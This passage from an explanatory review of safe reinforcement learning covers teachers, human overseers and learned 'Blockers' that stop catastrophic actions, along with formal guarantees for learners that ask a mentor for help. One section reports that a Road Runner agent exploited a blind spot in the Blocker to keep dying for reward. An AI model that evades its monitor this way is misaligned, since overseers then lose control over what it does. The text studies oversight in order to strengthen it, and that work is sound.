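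Their own method multiplies probabilities as Policy Shaping does, but the adviser supplies its probabilities before the learner acts. Suppose the walker's policy gives "forward" a probability of 0.5, "back" and "inland" 0.2 each, and "over" 0.1. The adviser gives "over" a 0 and each of the other moves a 1. After multiplying and rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.56 for "forward", 0.22 each for "back" and "inland", and 0 for "over". The learner can't choose "over" while the adviser gives it a 0, however strongly its own policy comes to favour that move.

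In one of Plisnier and colleagues' test tasks, a robot drives on a table. When it gets too close to the edge, a backup program makes it turn until it no longer faces the edge. The program allows only one action during the turn, so changing the learner's policy can't change that action's probability of 1, and the policy-gradient update is exactly zero. Plisnier and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the backup can cover large parts of the task without disturbing what the robot learns elsewhere. However, the robot gets no practice choosing actions near the edge, so the backup has to stay in place.

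### Exploring close to familiar states

The learner can also call the teacher whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state. In 2012, García and Fernández published PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), an algorithm that does this. Its teacher is an automatic controller that performs the task safely but not very well.

In the first phase, the learner builds up a memory of cases, each of which pairs a state with an action. In every new state, the learner finds the nearest stored state. If that state is within a distance θ, the learner takes the stored action. Otherwise, the controller acts, and the learner stores the new state and the controller's action as a new case. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states when the controller performs the task, which was 0.3 for a simulated helicopter. By the end of this phase, the learner rarely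 needs the controller.

Calling the controller in unfamiliar states greatly reduces crashes. When García and Fernández recorded 100 of the controller's flights and had a learner copy the action from the nearest of 600,000 stored cases, the helicopter kept crashing. As with behavioural cloning, small copying errors took it into states its teacher had never visited. When the learner used the threshold to decide when to call the controller, it flew without crashing, with a memory limited to 49,735 cases.

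So far the learner can only imitate. In the second phase, the program adds small random changes, with standard deviation σ, to the stored actions. If a change takes the learner further than θ from every stored state, the controller acts until the learner is back in the familiar region. A changed action replaces the old one only if it worked better than expected and the whole attempt earned a total reward close to the best so far. New cases from good attempts also enter the memory, so the familiar region gradually moves towards better ways of doing the task.

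The value of σ determines how much risk the learner takes. García and Fernández recommend starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too great. They tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Smaller random changes | Larger random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | No collisions in 500 attempts; slight improvement | Highest reward; 78.8 collisions in 500 attempts |
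| Balancing a pole | Fewer failures; lower reward | Higher reward; about half the failures in the first third of training |
| Hovering a helicopter | No crashes in 5,000 flights; moderate improvement | Near-optimal flying; some crashes |
| Running a company | No bankruptcies in 100 attempts; lower profits | Highest profits; a few bankruptcies |

The helicopter results are the most encouraging. The controller averaged about −78,000 points per flight. With a medium σ, the learner's total over 5,000 flights works out to about −36,000 per flight, less than half the controller's loss, and it never crashed. A higher σ improved the average to about −15,000 but caused some crashes. An evolutionary method that won a helicopter competition in 2009 earned slightly more reward than the learner with the higher σ, but crashed significantly more often.

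In the parking task, most of the improvement required collisions. The controller's route went around the far side of an obstacle. With larger random changes (a higher σ), the learner found a shorter route on the other side, but it hit something in about 16% of its attempts. Raising σ further caused more collisions and lowered the total reward.

PI-SRL assumes that familiar states are safe and that the controller can rescue the learner from unfamiliar ones. García and Fernández made the car's steering less reliable after the first phase to show how these assumptions can fail. The same stored cases then led to repeated collisions, even with σ at 0. They also chose tasks where the straight-line distance between two lists of measurements was already known to be a useful measure of similarity. It would be a poor measure for camera images, where a dangerous change may affect only a few pixels.

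The sharp threshold is another weakness, as the two researchers note in their survey. With θ at 0.3, the teacher gives no help when the helicopter is at a distance of 0.29 but takes full control at 0.31. By then it may be too late to recover. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2019) presents in detail their next algorithm, PR-SRL, which makes the switch gradual. The probability of following the teacher rises along an S-shaped curve as the learner moves away from familiar states. With one possible curve, the teacher would choose the action 5% of the time at a distance of 0.15, 50% at 0.24 and 88% at 0.30.

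The teacher therefore starts helping earlier, but the learner sometimes still acts alone where PI-SRL would always have called the teacher. With the same curve, it would act alone 2% of the time at a distance of 0.36. A designer can shift the curve so that the teacher takes over sooner, but the learner then calls for help more often and gets less practice.

### A person blocks the dangerous actions

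The teachers in these tests were programs that could respond at every step. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested how far a person could prevent catastrophes, and whether a program could then take over the job. They used three Atari games and decided for each which event would count as a catastrophe:

- In Pong, the learner's paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen.
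- In Space Invaders, the learner shoots its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the learner loses a life on the first level.

For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the learner was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the action, a safe one replaced it, and the learner received a penalty. The program recorded each state, the proposed action, and whether the researcher blocked it.

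Saunders and colleagues then used these records to train a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block even slightly suspicious actions, because allowing a catastrophe is worse than slowing learning with needless blocks. The person then stopped watching, and the learner trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours with the Blocker in place.

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw it, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by 98%, from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000. At that rate, a learner would still die about 100 times in a million frames.

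The first version of the Road Runner Blocker did much worse. Dying at a particular moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where a learner can earn more points than on the difficult second level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another way. It ran along the top of the screen and waited for the Coyote in the corner, which probably looked different from anything in the Blocker's training data. The death rate rose almost to what it would have been with no oversight.

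Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The earlier failure shows that a high score on past examples is not enough, because a learner that earns more reward by dying will repeat any fatal action the Blocker misses. A cliff walker that steps at random does not exploit the teacher's blind spots in this way.

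### A penalty did not replace the Blocker

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the learner could do without the Blocker once it had learned from the person's penalties. The learner still received a penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing stopped it from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could gain by breaking the rule. The learner caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but the rate never seemed to reach zero in any game.

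To find out why, they counted how often a trained Pong learner attempted a catastrophic action while the Blocker was active. The average was 0.012 attempts per game, or about one every 80 games. It fell to 0.003 when they switched off learning, and to 0 when they also made the learner always choose its most probable action. Choosing the most probable action while learning continued did not help, so random moves were not the main cause.

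The researchers conclude that the learner was forgetting. Once it had mastered the game, it rarely met the forbidden situation, and training on other situations changed the same network. The probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Without the Blocker, it would have had to cause a new catastrophe every so often to relearn to avoid them. Feedback that comes after an action can therefore fail to prevent both the first catastrophe and later ones.

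The Pong Blocker was more reliable. It also worked with learners that used other algorithms, even one previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone. This is good evidence that a person's decisions can be reused when the safety rule is as simple as keeping the paddle away from the bottom.

### How long would a person have to watch?

The person's time depends on three numbers, which Saunders and colleagues multiply:

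time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophic one × catastrophic examples needed

In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker trained on 120 catastrophic examples. This gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of the person's time.

Collecting examples of catastrophes takes much longer when the learner is already careful. After training, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. At 0.8 seconds per observation, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest having the learner look for dangerous situations while a person is there to block them. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the learner could walk off ledges in many rooms, they estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year before the learner had reached them all.

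Even this calculation covers only catastrophes that a person can recognize and avert at the last moment, which the researchers chose deliberately. Losing a point in Pong is different because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and the teacher would need to be good at the game to notice it. The method also needs an environment slow enough for a person to react, which rules out many fast physical tasks unless another safety system acts when the person can't.

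### Reducing the need for a human watcher

Later researchers tried to shorten this period of supervision or get more out of it. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), the learner first imitates demonstrations and then also learns from interventions. The paper describes the earlier method as training agents "without a single catastrophe", which is true of Pong and Space Invaders but not of Road Runner. It also describes a related system by Hilleli and El-Yaniv, in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy learned from demonstrations. The learner then trains on what the safe policy did, so it is shown how to recover as well as being stopped.

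*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) adds a learned model of the environment, which is meant to reduce how much practice and human oversight the agent needs. A model could in principle predict a catastrophe that has never happened. Saunders and colleagues compare this to the way chemists know to avoid certain substances even if nobody has ever been exposed to them.

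García and Fernández describe an earlier method by Geramifard and colleagues that checks each action against a model before the learner takes it. If the action is too likely to lead to a forbidden state, the teacher's action replaces it. The teacher can ignore the learner until there is a problem, but someone has to specify the forbidden states and supply at least a partial model of the task.

Another option is to train the teacher itself where accidents do little harm. Yang, Simão and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), train a program called the guide in a simulator or laboratory, before it knows what the later task will be. The guide receives penalties for unsafe events and learns to explore widely while keeping those penalties low. A second program, the student, then learns the real task. In one version, the guide takes control whenever the student's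 behaviour is unsafe, and the student imitates the guide more closely while the student is still unreliable.

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the laboratory is also safe in the real task if the laboratory version preserves everything that affects safety and sets a penalty limit that is at least as strict. The first condition is hard to meet. For example, a guide trained only on dry floors has no such guarantee on a wet one. The guarantee also allows a few unsafe actions, because "safe" means that the expected penalty per attempt stays below the limit. This may be acceptable when a mistake causes only a scratch, but not when a single mistake is fatal.

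On physical robots, even the largely automated UniIntervene++ of Lin and colleagues kept a person as the last safeguard. Takeover studies of this kind mostly measure success, training time and human effort. One exception is Liu, Mai and colleagues' socket task, where having an operator cut emergency stops from 15 to 2. That is an 87% reduction, close to the nine in ten of the cliff example. But it comes from a single hour in each condition, and an emergency stop is a near miss that another safety system has already caught. (The drop in safety violations with GAINS came from a comparison between learners that all had human help.)

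### When asking for help comes with a guarantee

Experiments can show that a learner had no accidents in a particular test, but not that it will have none elsewhere. A mathematical guarantee is difficult because a learner may be unable to tell a safe action from a dangerous one before trying it. Suppose one untried action earns a reward of 1 at every step, and another leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. If the learner has no information about which is which, any rule for choosing between them will fail in one of the two possible cases.

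A guarantee must therefore assume that mistakes are reversible, that the learner starts with some knowledge of the dangers, or that it can get help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a result for the third case. As in Clouse's Ask for Help, the learner can act or let an adviser act in its place. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least some small probability of taking the best action.

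From time to time, the learner picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and plans the best policy for it. It takes an action itself only if every remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would sometimes take that action. Otherwise it delegates the step to the adviser and uses what happens to update its hypotheses.

Suppose a walker in fog knows there is a cliff on its left or its right. The adviser might walk forward in either case, so the walker can safely do so too. It can't safely go left, because the adviser would never do that if the cliff were on the left. If the walker delegates and the adviser steps left, the walker can rule out a cliff on that side and step left itself next time.

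Kosoy's bounds depend on how far ahead the learner plans, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If this horizon grows 10,000-fold, from 10,000 to 100 million steps, the bound on the number of delegated steps grows only tenfold, and the bound on the learner's average loss compared with the best policy falls to a tenth of its earlier value. The learner can also do better than the adviser, since it only needs the adviser to try the best action occasionally.

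The guarantee still leaves a small risk that the learner drops the true hypothesis, because it drops hypotheses that have become very improbable. The bound on this risk shrinks as the horizon grows, but the bounds weaken as the list of hypotheses gets longer. The guarantee also requires finite numbers of states and actions, so it works for a grid but not for a robot that measures its position on a continuous scale and never sees exactly the same state twice.

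### Many small risks

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) allow situations to vary continuously. At each step, the learner either acts or asks the teacher, whom they call a mentor, what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of these probabilities. The learner never observes them, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't find out how close they came to a crash.

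The first result is that, without further assumptions, a learner that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one gives no information about the other sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the learner may ask 1,000 questions in a million steps. It then has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If about half the guesses are wrong, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Even if each mistake carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the learner's chance of surviving them all is about 0.001%.

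Plaut and colleagues then show that the learner can avoid this under two conditions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. This excludes the arbitrary pattern of sections above. The second, which they call local generalization, is that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Formally, if x and x′ are two situations, the mentor's action for x′ may add at most

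L × (distance between x and x′)

to the risk in x, where L is a fixed number. If L is 0.02 and the situations are 0.1 apart, for example, borrowing the answer adds a risk of at most 0.002.

The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that agree with the mentor's answers. It usually follows one of these policies, but it asks the mentor on a small random share of steps to keep the weights accurate. It also asks whenever the mentor has not taken the proposed action in a situation close enough to the current one.

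This resembles the threshold θ in PI-SRL, with two differences. The learner measures the distance only to situations in which the mentor chose the same action, so the mentor's choice of "left" in a nearby situation does not justify going right. The permitted distance also shrinks as the total number of steps grows, because a learner that has to survive for longer must take less risk at each step.

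Under these two conditions, both the share of steps on which the learner asks and its total extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero as the number of steps grows. The speed depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With one number, halving the bound on the extra risk takes about 8 times as many steps, and halving the bound on the share of questions takes about 64 times as many (ignoring logarithmic terms). With 12 numbers, as in García and Fernández's helicopter task, the factors are about 34 million and 10¹⁵. These are upper limits for the worst case, and a real learner may do much better, but the bounds offer little practical assurance for a task like the helicopter.

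### Earning reward as well as surviving

A robot that stands still may avoid every catastrophe without doing anything useful. The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could avoid catastrophe and also earn a high reward when some mistakes are irreversible and it gets no second attempts. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), shows that it can, even with infinitely many states. The learner's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

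If a method is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every environment that meets the assumptions, it must stay close enough to the mentor's behaviour to earn a similar reward. The learner therefore needs no new algorithm to earn that reward. However, avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment does not guarantee a high reward there.

Kosoy's learner can surpass a mediocre adviser, whereas the learner in the 2025 paper is only guaranteed to match its mentor. But the 2025 learner doesn't need to start with a finite list of possible worlds or visit the same states repeatedly. Both approaches assume that the learner can always ask before acting and that the answer arrives in time. Saunders and colleagues had to slow down their games to give a person enough time to respond.

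The guarantees also differ in whether the teacher can make mistakes. Kosoy's requires an adviser who never enters a trap. Those in the two papers on mentors allow mistakes, but are then weaker. If a human mentor has a 0.1% chance of leading the walker over the cliff on each crossing, a learner that exactly matches this risk has a 63% chance of at least one fall in 1,000 crossings. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor for a high-stakes task is almost always safe, it may be better not to use a learning system for it.
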